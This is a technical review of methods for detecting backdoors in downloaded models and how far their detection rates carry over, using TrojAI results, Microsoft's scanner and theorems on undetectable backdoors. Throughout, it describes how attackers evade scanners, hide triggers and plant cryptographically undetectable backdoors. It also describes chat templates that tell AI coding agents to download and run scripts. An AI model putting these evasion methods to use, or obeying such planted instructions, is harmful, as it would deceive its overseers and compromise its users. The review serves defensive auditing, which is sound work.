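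An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, even the weakest setting cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 50%. This is encouraging, but they tried it on only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The choice of anchor also affects the trigger's score. With a Llama anchor for a Qwen suspect, the score fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4.

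### Reading the trigger from a fine-tune

If the suspect model is a fine-tune of a known public model, the buyer can subtract the public model's weights from the suspect's to see what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model.

For every token in the vocabulary, the method multiplies the token's internal representation by the change in the weights and measures the size of the result. A large result means fine-tuning changed how the model handles that token. Khilar takes the representations from the trusted base model, so this step is safe even if the suspect model is unsafe.

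The raw measurement is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model and compares each token with its usual score:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\sigma(k)$ is the score of token $k$ in the suspect model, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores among the clean fine-tunes. The method computes $z$ at several places in the early layers, takes each token's highest value, discards punctuation and short fragments, and reports the top remaining token. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates.

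The scan identified a real trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two small models and six trigger phrases. It did so in 12 of 14 when the attacker left the first six layers untouched.

Attackers who know the detection method are much better at evading it. Khilar added the detector's own score to the training objective as a penalty, and trigger recovery fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean prompts did not change. Another attack kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and made harmless changes to those layers instead, which brought recovery to 0 of 16. In the penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places scanned, so a longer list of candidates might catch it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would produce.

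None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters. Khilar points to another weights-only detector whose ROC-AUC dropped from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Until someone tests the new method at that size, its perfect score is weak evidence that it would work on the models most organisations download.

### Comparing the options

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Triggers it suits | Clean base model required? |
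|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight classifiers | Weights | Building a labelled collection of models; scans are then usually quick | Those resembling the ones in the collection | Not always, but a reference model helps |
| Trigger inversion | Weights and usually some clean inputs | Minutes to many hours per model | Patches or words, in models with few possible outputs | No |
| Activation probes | Weights and suitable example prompts | Low once the examples exist | Any that appear in the inputs tested | Only for methods that compare activations, such as Kumar's |
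| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens) | 510 generations plus scoring, with no training | Fixed phrases, preferably with a fixed reply | No |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | Fine-tuning a whole model for each suspect | Topics and situations | Yes, preferably from the same family |
| Token reading (Khilar) | Weights, without running the suspect | About five clean fine-tunes for each base model | Words or phrases added by fine-tuning | Yes, the exact base model |

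None of these methods works for a customer who can only send queries to a hosted model. For a downloaded language model, Microsoft's scanner is a sensible place to start because it needs no training and no base model. If the buyer is also worried about triggers that are topics or situations, activation matching is worth the extra effort, since it covers these triggers and the scanner is most likely to miss them. The hospital should use trigger inversion instead, with the search limited to marks covering 2% of the image, because its claim is about marks of that size.

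The buyer should fix the settings and the threshold before scanning. The buyer can first plant backdoors of the feared type in a few similar models and scan those to measure the detection rate, which the hospital lists with its evidence.

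## How well detector scores carry over to unfamiliar models

Most buyers will rely on a detection rate that somebody else measured on other models, rather than plant backdoors in test models of their own. The best evidence on how well such a rate carries over comes from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for US intelligence. The program's final report appeared in January 2026.

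### How TrojAI tested detectors

Research teams competed in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model, such as road-sign classifiers or malware detectors. The evaluators, led by NIST, trained a batch of models for each round, 19,264 across the whole programme, and put backdoors in about half of each batch. They released part of each batch so that the teams could develop detectors, and hid the rest.

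*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard for detectors. Each team submitted its detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on hidden models and posted the score. The container had no network connection while it ran, so nobody could examine the hidden models by hand or adjust the detector partway through. This makes the scores more trustworthy than those inventors report from testing their own detectors on their own models.

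Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, which might have let them tune a detector to the hidden test models by trial and error. The evaluators kept a separate holdout set to check for this. In the round they examined, detectors scored no better on the test set than on the holdout set.

The choice of score caused more trouble. The early rounds used cross-entropy, which for a single model is

$$L = -\bigl[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

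where $p$ is the detector's stated probability of a backdoor, and $y$ is 1 if there is one and 0 if there isn't. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.69. If a detector gives a clean model a probability of 0.999, the loss is 6.9, but at 0.9 it is only 2.3. The verdict is equally wrong in both cases, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. In the round on PDF malware detectors, one team allowed its detector only two answers, 0 and 0.92, and got the round's lowest loss, 0.147. Another of its submissions had a worse loss, 0.244, but was better at telling backdoored models from clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 against 0.958. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure.

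### Detectors tuned to one round

NIST warns on the leaderboard's website that a score applies only to the dataset it was measured on and does not indicate a detector's general quality. The evaluators tested this by running detectors from each of three rounds on the models from the other two. The rounds were held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and all used road-sign classifiers. The task was the same each time, and the signs were all synthetic images on road backgrounds.

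Even so, the scores often did not carry over. The ARM-UCSD team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team improved over time, and its February 2021 detectors also worked well on the August models and fairly well on the December ones. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, but by February the team had already had access to models from both earlier rounds. A buyer's detector, by contrast, is older than the model it has to scan. None of the earlier detectors that the report singles out did well on the newer February models, and the best of them carried over only a little.

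Some detectors also memorised the released models. Three early submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers in the February round scored very well on the released models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the released models and better on the hidden ones.

The sharpest drop came with language models. In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams had a ROC-AUC of 1.0. The backdoors in that round were easy to spot because the evaluators had trained the models to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed reply. When prompted with "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" always completed the phrase. The evaluators then switched to backdoors that changed the content of an answer. One such model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a made-up product, often one that suited the question. In the October 2024 round,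 every detector scored below 0.6.

The teams had about the same number of released models to learn from in both rounds, 12 in April and 11 in October, so having too few examples probably doesn't explain the drop. The new kind of behaviour is a more likely cause, although the models differed in other ways too. This is also a reason to be cautious about Microsoft's scanner, since most of the models it was tested on shared one trigger and one fixed reply.

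### Less reliable backdoors

An attacker who accepts an unreliable backdoor may need fewer poisoned examples to plant it. The evaluators therefore tested whether detectors developed on reliable backdoors could also find less reliable ones. They used models they had trained for two of the rounds but left out because the triggers did not work often enough.

The official round for the April 2024 language models required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators found 12 models left out of that round that still performed well on ordinary questions but whose triggers all fell short of 95%. They tested these 12 models with the four detectors that had perfect scores in the official round. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

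The other round, from August 2023, covered smaller models that answer questions by picking out a passage of text. The evaluators ran every detector submitted up to March 2024. They measured the backdoors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's chosen answer. The official models all scored above 0.75, while most of the left-out ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Despite this difference, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

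The language-model result depends on an official test set of only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoored model in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time. The low score is also uncertain, because with 12 backdoored models and six clean ones, a detector that guesses at random could easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The worst detector almost certainly got worse, since a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5 is too large to be chance, but its true score on such models could be well above 0.5.

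Scores fell less in the question-answering round, which is odd because its backdoors were much weaker. One possible reason is selection, since a perfect score can only fall, whereas the question-answering result includes mediocre detectors whose scores had less room to fall. But the better detectors in that round did not drop noticeably more than the others, so selection is unlikely to be the full explanation. Another possible reason is that the teams had 120 released models to learn from in the question-answering round, ten times as many as in the other. And if the language-model detectors relied on memorised phrases, they would have had less to find when a model had learned its backdoor less thoroughly.

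A separate backdoor experiment from the April 2024 round suggests that scores may also depend on where the planted reply appeared in the training text. The evaluators trained probes on the models' activations to recognise when a backdoor was about to act. The probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 on models trained with the reply always straight after the trigger, but 0.865 on models trained with the reply anywhere later in the text.

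Across all these models, the more reliable backdoors were much easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.82 between the attack success rate and the probe's score. The correlation was 0.48 among models with an immediate reply and −0.20 among the rest, so most of the apparent effect of reliability came from where the reply was placed. If most of the 12 left-out models were trained with replies in varying positions, that may be why they were hard to detect, rather than their low success rate. Either way, an attacker could make detection harder by varying the reply's position in the training examples.

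Poorly trained models could be another problem, because a detector may respond to poor training as well as to a weak backdoor. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), a public collection of left-out models that includes some from the question-answering round, comes with a warning that its models may be poorly trained.

### Learning rate, training length and size

After each round, the evaluators also looked for the conditions under which detectors work (IARPA, 2024). For the better detectors, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from a model's properties whether each detector would judge it correctly. The properties that often mattered included the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

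| Round | Models that detectors judged more accurately | Models that they judged less accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | Fewer than 4 epochs: 94% | 4 or more epochs: 75% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Learning rate above 0.0000003: 85% | At or below 0.0000003: 68% |
| Review sentiment, April 2021 | Fewer than 94 epochs: 89% | 94 or more epochs: 81% |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | Learning rate below 0.001: 61% | 0.001 or above: 50% |
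| Road signs, September 2022 | More than 15 classes: 87% | Fewer than 15 classes: 76% |

A higher learning rate went with better detection in one round and worse detection in another, so a buyer can't correct a published detection rate with a simple rule. These results are also only correlations, because the evaluators did not change one property at a time. In the February 2021 round, they had about 300 models to represent some 900 million possible combinations of properties. Still, a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points matters. The hospital's X-ray classifier has only two classes, so a detection rate from road-sign models with dozens of classes could be too optimistic for it.

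The network's architecture and the source of its training data usually made little difference to detectors' accuracy, but there were exceptions. In the August 2023 question-answering round, detectors were right about 94% of models built on MobileBERT but only 74% of those built on TinyRoBERTa, another small language model.

A detector's results also depend on its settings. The evaluators ran one detector for PDF malware models with hundreds of different settings and found that its results tended to vary most on the models it classified poorly. A buyer can therefore repeat a scan with slightly different settings and place little trust in a verdict that changes.

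The falling accuracy of weight analysis on larger models suggests that size is also a concern. Reese and colleagues say that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores of April 2024 show that this claim is too broad for simple backdoors, but the October results support it for subtler ones.

### Combining several teams' detectors

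Combining detectors should help if they make different mistakes. The evaluators took each team's best submission and trained a program to merge the answers. The merged answer had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of the first 11 rounds. In the May 2021 round, on models that pick out names in text, cross-entropy fell from 0.297 for the best single detector to 0.164 for the merged answer. In another analysis, combinations of several teams' detectors beat combinations from a single team, although the gains did not always carry over to the holdout models.

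Reese and colleagues explain the benefit of combining detectors with Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which states that if many independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. A majority of five independent detectors that are each right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time. But if all five fail on the same models, the majority is right only 80% of the time. TrojAI's detectors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the teams learned from the same released models and mostly looked for the same few traces.

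The merging program also had to learn how much weight to give each detector, using models from the same round that the evaluators already knew to be clean or backdoored. A buyer with an unfamiliar model has no comparable set of models with known answers. Running two or three detectors that look for different traces is still worthwhile, but a buyer shouldn't expect the improvement TrojAI measured.

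### What TrojAI did not test

A detection rate from TrojAI is at best a guess for the kinds of model and backdoor that the programme tested little or not at all. Its largest models had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above about 7 billion as a gap in their evidence. They also did not test speech and audio models, agents (which carry out tasks with software tools), or reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). Open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 arrived after the programme had ended. Work on backdoors planted during the later stages of language-model training was limited.

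### Questions for a vendor who quotes a detection rate

Suppose a vendor tells the hospital that its scanner "detects 95% of backdoors". The hospital should ask:

- What were the test models? The vendor should give their size, task, number of classes and training settings. If the models were all road-sign classifiers, the hospital has little reason to expect 95% on X-rays.
- How many were there, and how many were clean? Finding 19 backdoors out of 20 and finding 950 out of 1,000 both give 95%, but the first figure is much less certain.
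- Is 95% the share of backdoored models flagged, or a ROC-AUC of 0.95? A ROC-AUC does not show how many backdoors the scanner finds at the threshold it actually uses. In either case, the hospital needs the false positive rate at that threshold.
- What did the backdoors do, and how often did they work? The hospital fears a mark that turns "urgent" into "routine" on more than 10% of urgent scans. A test in which every trigger worked at least 95% of the time leaves out most of that range.
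- Who held the test models, and had the developers seen others from the same batch? The most useful figure is the score on the first new batch, before anyone retuned the scanner.
- If the product combines several detectors, which models did the vendor use to decide how much weight each one gets? Those models should not also be in the test.
- Will the vendor scan some models that the hospital supplies? The hospital could have a contractor train 20 small X-ray classifiers, plant marks in half of them and keep the answers secret until the vendor has reported its results.

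## Reading a clean result

Suppose the hospital also downloads an open language model to draft discharge letters. It runs Microsoft's scanner on it, and the scanner flags nothing. How much this should reassure the hospital depends on the scanner's error rates and on the prior probability, or how likely a backdoor was before the scan.

### From a clean scan to a probability

We assume for now a prior of 1%, so 100 of 10,000 models like this one would have a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a planted fixed reply, a sensitivity of 88%, and none of 13 clean models. At those rates, it would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models, miss 12, and pass all 9,900 clean models. Of the 9,912 models with a clean result, 12, or 0.12%, would have a backdoor.

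Bayes' rule does this calculation for any inputs. With prior $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Odds are often easier to work with. Whatever the prior, a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, which here is 5/41, or about one eighth.

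The calculation assumes that the attacker did not prepare for the scanner. If a share $a$ of backdoors come from attackers who adapt and are never caught, the miss rate rises from $1-s$ to $a + (1-a)(1-s)$.

| Prior | After a clean result, if no attackers adapt | If half adapt | If all adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.056% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.56% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 10% |

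When half of the attackers adapt, the scanner misses 56 of the 100 backdoors, and adaptive attackers built 50 of those 56. The scan mostly catches backdoors built by careless attackers, so a buyer who worries mainly about skilled attackers learns much less from it.

"Never caught" is a pessimistic assumption, because evading detection can weaken a backdoor. It did in the test by Haselhorst and colleagues, though not in Khilar's.

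### How uncertain the error rates are

Even if the hospital's model came from the same population as the test models, 41 models are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 96%. The upper limit on the false positive rate $f$ is the value at which all 13 clean models would pass only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-f)^{13} = 0.05$ gives about 21%. With these limits, a clean result lowers a 1% prior probability of a backdoor to between 0.04% and 0.33%, assuming attackers don't adapt to the audit.

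The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval treats the 41 models as independent cases even though they all had the same trigger and reply. Results also varied by model family. The scanner flagged all 12 Phi-4-mini models and 10 of the 12 Llama models, but only 4 of the 6 small Qwen models. At the Qwen sensitivity of 67%, a clean result lowers a 1% prior to 0.34%. The hospital's model may belong to none of these families, and detectors often do worse on unfamiliar models.

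### What a flag would mean

The false positive rate has little effect on the probability that a model with a clean result has a backdoor, but it almost completely determines the probability that a flagged model has one. If the scanner never flags a clean model, every flagged model has a backdoor. At a false positive rate of 21%, the scanner would flag about 2,000 of the 9,900 clean models along with 88 backdoored ones, so only 4% of flagged models would have a backdoor. That share would rise to 15% at a false positive rate of 5%, and to 47% at a rate of 1%. Microsoft's results on 13 clean models are compatible with all of these false positive rates.

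A similar problem affects detectors that report a probability. The TrojAI teams developed theirs on batches in which about half the models had backdoors. Suppose such a detector is well calibrated for those batches and gives a model a 90% chance of being backdoored. For a buyer whose prior is 1%, the same result implies a chance of only about 8%.

Some false alarms are likely, because clean models can have trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the harmless example of starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:", which makes a language model answer in Spanish and is mechanically much like a trigger. The post is right that a search for any unusual response will turn up many innocent ones, but it goes too far in concluding that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Microsoft's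 scanner recovered working triggers without being told the behaviour.

In Microsoft's tests, the scanner nearly flagged a clean model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It found a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology that made the model's answers unusually alike, and the score came close to the threshold.

The hospital can investigate a flag in a way it can't investigate a clean result, because Microsoft's scanner returns the suspicious phrase. The hospital can add the phrase to the start of a few hundred discharge notes and read the resulting letters. If the phrase makes the model leave out drug allergies, that finding matters far more than the 4% or 47%.

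### When ordinary tests find no failures

The hospital will also test the model by having it draft letters and checking them. If the model fails on a fraction $p$ of letters, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen letters all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. If 3,000 letters have no failures, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

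That bound holds only for notes drawn the same way as the test notes. If none of the hospital's usual notes contain the trigger, a model with a perfectly reliable backdoor could still have a failure rate of zero on them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested each of Microsoft's 41 test models on 114 prompts, half with the trigger and half without. On the 57 ordinary prompts, 35 of the models never gave the planted reply. The rule of three would put each of those models' failure rate below about 5%, and that bound held for ordinary prompts. With the trigger present, the same models gave the planted reply at least 80% of the time, and usually every time.

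Adding random phrases to the prompts barely helps. A 50,000-token vocabulary allows $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible three-token triggers, so a million random attempts would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one. At 1,000 attempts a second, trying half of the possibilities would take nearly 2,000 years.

This assumes that only the exact trigger works, but many planted backdoors also respond to inexact ones, which can make them much easier to find. If any one of the three tokens were enough, about 180 of the million random phrases would contain one, and the tester would probably notice. If any two of the three were needed, the chance of finding the backdoor would be below 1%.

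Random testing can therefore catch a backdoor that also responds to inputs close to its trigger, but an attacker can train the model to ignore them. *Lethe* (2025), a study of removing backdoors from language models, describes stricter designs that need two or more triggers at once. Two separate three-token phrases would have about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ combinations. The study also describes triggers based on topic, sentence structure or writing style, which random strings of tokens would hardly ever produce.

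If the hospital fears that the model treats some patients differently, it can write test notes about many kinds of patient and apply the rule of three to each group separately. With 300 notes about patients on dialysis and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for that group is 1%.

### Why clean scans do not multiply

Suppose the hospital runs three scanners, each with a sensitivity of 88%, and none of them flags the model. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same backdoor only about 0.2% of the time, and the probability of a backdoor would fall from a prior of 1% to about 0.002%. If they all miss the same backdoors, the second and third scans add no information, and the probability stays at 0.12%, where the first scan left it.

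The truth is probably in between. Suppose that a share $c$ of backdoors leave no trace that any of the scanners looks for, and that each scanner independently misses a fraction $m$ of the rest. Then the chance that $k$ scanners all miss a backdoor is

$$c + (1-c)\,m^k$$

If $c$ is 6%, about half of each scanner's miss rate, three clean scans lower the probability of a backdoor from the 1% prior to 0.06%. Adding more scanners would barely lower it further, because they would all miss the same 6% of backdoors.

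Microsoft's comparison of its scanner with two rivals, BAIT and ICLScan, suggests that different scanners tend to do worse on the same models, though three model families are too few to be sure. All three scanners did worst on the small Qwen models, where Microsoft's caught 67%, BAIT 43% and ICLScan none. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT both did best on Phi-4-mini and next best on Llama.

The TrojAI data cover many more detectors. Reese and colleagues found that the outputs of the better detectors in the first nine rounds had an average correlation between 0.68 and 0.87 in each set of models. These correlations partly reflect shared accuracy, so they are weaker evidence of shared errors than they look. If two detectors were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, their verdicts would still have a correlation of 0.64 on a batch that was half backdoored. Many of the detectors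 were also successive versions from the same team.

A more useful test is whether combining the detectors helps on new models. The evaluators trained two kinds of program to merge the detectors' answers, then tried them on the holdout models from those nine rounds. A merged answer beat the best single detector in five rounds and lost in four. In the second round, one merging program had a cross-entropy of 0.267 on its training models but 0.716 on the holdout models, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Reese and colleagues suspect overfitting, possibly worsened by detectors that make similar errors, and consider the best single detectors more reliable than either merging program.

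An attacker may also find a design that gets past every available scanner. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a post on the forum of the model repository Hugging Face, invites readers to find the trigger sentence hidden in one of seven small language models. The organisers tried a range of published scanners and report that every one that could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. They believe the scanners look for statistical traces of learning that their way of building the backdoor doesn't leave. This is their own account, and the post doesn't name the scanners. But if they are right, a buyer could run all these scanners on the backdoored model and get only clean results.

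A buyer can measure some of this dependence by planting backdoors in, say, 20 test models and recording which ones each scanner misses, as well as how many. If two scanners each miss three, together they catch all 20 when their misses don't overlap, but only 17 when they miss the same three.

### Where the prior might come from

The obvious way to set a prior is to look at how often people have found backdoors in released models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case in which forensic analysis confirmed a backdoor learned into a released model's weights. Backdoored models also circulate as research samples. Microsoft's team downloaded two of its 41 backdoored models from Hugging Face, and both had "backdoor" in their names.

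Investigators do find malicious code and instructions packaged with models in circulation. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, the weights were followed by a Windows program for remotely controlling the victim's computer.

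The other three come closer to a backdoor. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), whenever a user types "What is", these models instruct AI coding agents to download and run a script. This behaviour is hidden and has a trigger, but the attacker put it in the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt, rather than in the weights. An audit of the weights alone could have correctly found no backdoor in them and passed all five models.

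Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the hospital can't use that as its prior. The scan looked for a different kind of attack and could count only what was still online. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes 13 repositories that Hugging Face disabled on 24 November, the same day the security firm JFrog found a fake model there containing a password-stealing program. Removal from one site doesn't end the risk either. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that Hugging Face had disabled all five of Düzgün's repositories by 29 November, but an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another distributor.

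The lack of confirmed weight backdoors is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful backdoor goes unnoticed. Planting one can also take little data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. That backdoor only made the model write gibberish, so one more useful to an attacker might take more work.

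A large survey would provide a better prior. If someone ran Microsoft's scanner on 1,000 models similar to the hospital's and it flagged none, the rule of three would put the rate of flagged models below 0.3%. Dividing by the sensitivity limits the rate of backdoored models to about 0.34% if no attackers adapt, or 0.68% if half do. If all of them adapt, the survey gives no limit.

Without such a survey, the hospital has to estimate the prior from the model's circumstances. All five of Düzgün's models were "uncensored" versions from two little-known accounts, so the hospital should set a higher prior for a model like that than for one taken directly from a well-known developer. The prior should also be higher if many people could have altered the model or if an attacker would gain a lot from controlling it.

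### Are these probabilities just invented?

Nobody has measured the 1% or the share of attackers who adapt, so a certificate stating "0.56% probability of a backdoor" would suggest more precision than the estimate has. The share of attackers who adapt is especially hard to estimate because it can change. Microsoft has published how its scanner works, so attackers can read it and adapt.

A hospital that deploys a model because a scan came back clean is assuming that the model was unlikely to have a backdoor to begin with, or that the scanner would have detected one planted by the attackers the hospital worries about. It relies on such an assumption even if it never estimates the probabilities. Writing the assumptions down lets other people challenge them.

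The hospital can also avoid picking an exact prior by working backwards from the risk it will accept. Suppose it will accept at most a 0.1% chance of a backdoor. After a clean scan, it meets that limit if the prior was below 0.8% and no attackers adapt, or below 0.18% if half do. If all of them adapt, the prior must already be below 0.1%. So whether the hospital's prior is 0.3% or 0.6%, the decision depends on whether it expects an adaptive attacker. If it does, another scan of the same kind is unlikely to help, and it should look for evidence about where the model came from.

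### Wording for an audit report

An audit report should give readers the information they need to do this calculation with their own prior, and should avoid the terms "free of backdoors" and "passed". Microsoft describes its scanner as one component of a wider defence and not a "silver bullet", and has not tested it on models that handle images or sound as well as text.

For the discharge-letter model, the auditors could write the following. The test results are invented, apart from Microsoft's published error rates.

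> We examined the model file whose hash appears in Annex A, looking for a fixed phrase of up to ten tokens that makes the model give nearly the same reply to any request. We had the weights, tokenizer and chat template, but not the training data, the training code or an honestly trained copy for comparison. We ran Microsoft's scanner once, using the version, settings and threshold listed in Annex B, which we fixed beforehand, and it did not flag the model. In Microsoft's tests, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models, all with the same trigger and reply (95% interval: 74% to 96%), and none of 13 clean models (the false positive rate could be as high as 21%). We also planted backdoors with varied triggers and replies in 20 copies of a similar model, and the scanner flagged 17 (95% interval: 62% to 97%). None of these backdoors was designed to evade the scanner. The model also drafted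 letters from 3,000 randomly chosen discharge notes from last year, and we found no serious errors. We are 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 0.1% for notes like these, but this result does not apply to notes that contain a trigger. We did not test for triggers that are topics, situations, writing styles or combinations of phrases, or for backdoors designed to evade this scanner, and some backdoors provably escape whole classes of tests. We did not examine the software that runs the model, and our findings do not apply to later versions of the file. We found no backdoor of the type we looked for, but we do not conclude that the model has none. We give no overall probability, because that depends on how likely the reader thinks an attack was and how skilled the attacker might be.

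## Backdoors that no inspection can detect

A better scanner might fix the failures described so far, such as the low scores in TrojAI's October 2024 round, but it could not get around the theorems in this section. They prove that for certain kinds of model, no test in a stated class, including tests not yet invented, does much better than guessing at detecting backdoors. Each theorem has conditions, and most models people download today do not meet all of them.

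### What "undetectable" means

Training uses random numbers, so running the same honest procedure twice gives two different model files. The honest procedure produces a probability distribution over files, and so does the attacker's procedure. An auditor receives one file and must decide which distribution it came from. Cryptographers measure how well a test does this by its advantage, which is its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. Guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect detector has an advantage of 1.

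A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage over guessing when it tries to tell the backdoored model from a clean one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, and an advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n^k$ for every $k$. A test that ran for billions of years might still succeed. These definitions come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022), which distinguishes black-box from white-box undetectability by the access the test has to the model.

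Statistical undetectability is stronger, because it puts no limit on computing time. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest files and $Q$ the distribution of backdoored ones. The total variation distance between them is

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_T \,\lvert Q(T) - P(T)\rvert$$

where $T$ runs over every set of files that a test could flag. $Q(T)$ is that test's sensitivity and $P(T)$ is its false positive rate. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, no test of any kind has an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

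Both definitions compare the backdoored file with files produced by one particular honest procedure. If no honest supplier would use that procedure, meeting either definition does not help an attacker avoid suspicion.

### Backdoors hidden from queries

The 2022 paper describes a hypothetical bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The supplier could sell applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

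The backdoor relies on digital signatures. A private key creates signatures, and a public key checks them. The backdoored classifier checks whether its input contains a valid signature. If so, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it answers exactly as the original classifier would. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

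Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that this signature-based backdoor works for any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* notes that all cryptographic protocols rely on them. A customer of a hosted model therefore can't rule out this kind of backdoor by sending queries, however many or well chosen. Watching other people use the backdoor doesn't let the customer trigger it on new inputs, because a signature for one input doesn't work for another.

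A buyer who has the weights can look for the signature check, which is an extra component inside the network. The 2022 proof doesn't establish that the check is hidden from someone who inspects the weights. The buyer still couldn't trigger the backdoor, but could reject the model for containing an unexplained signature check.

### Backdoors hidden from people who can read the weights

The 2022 paper's white-box results cover much simpler models. The main result is for random Fourier feature networks, which have a single layer between input and output. Their first set of weights is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the final set.

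The attacker runs the training honestly, on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Quanta compares ordinary random weights to a fuzzy ball, and the rigged ones to a ball with stripes that are visible from only one angle. In a space with many dimensions, that angle is very hard to find. Anyone who knows the secret direction can flip the classifier's answer by moving an input slightly along it.

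An efficient test could tell the two distributions apart only by solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard. The guarantee holds even if the auditor sees the training data and the random numbers. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA. That task is to find a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which random data vary slightly more than expected.

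These results also limit robustness certification. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in models from a robust training procedure, no correct, efficient test can certify honest models from that procedure as robust, meaning that no small change to an input alters the model's answer. Such a test would pass the honest models but reject the backdoored ones, because every input to a backdoored model has a small change that alters the answer. The test would therefore distinguish the two, which contradicts undetectability.

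### Extending the result with program obfuscation

Kalavasis and co-authors extended white-box undetectability in 2024 to a broader class of neural networks and to language models. As *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the method converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, hides the backdoor in the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The hiding step uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling programs so that no efficient test can tell apart two scrambled programs of the same size that compute the same thing.

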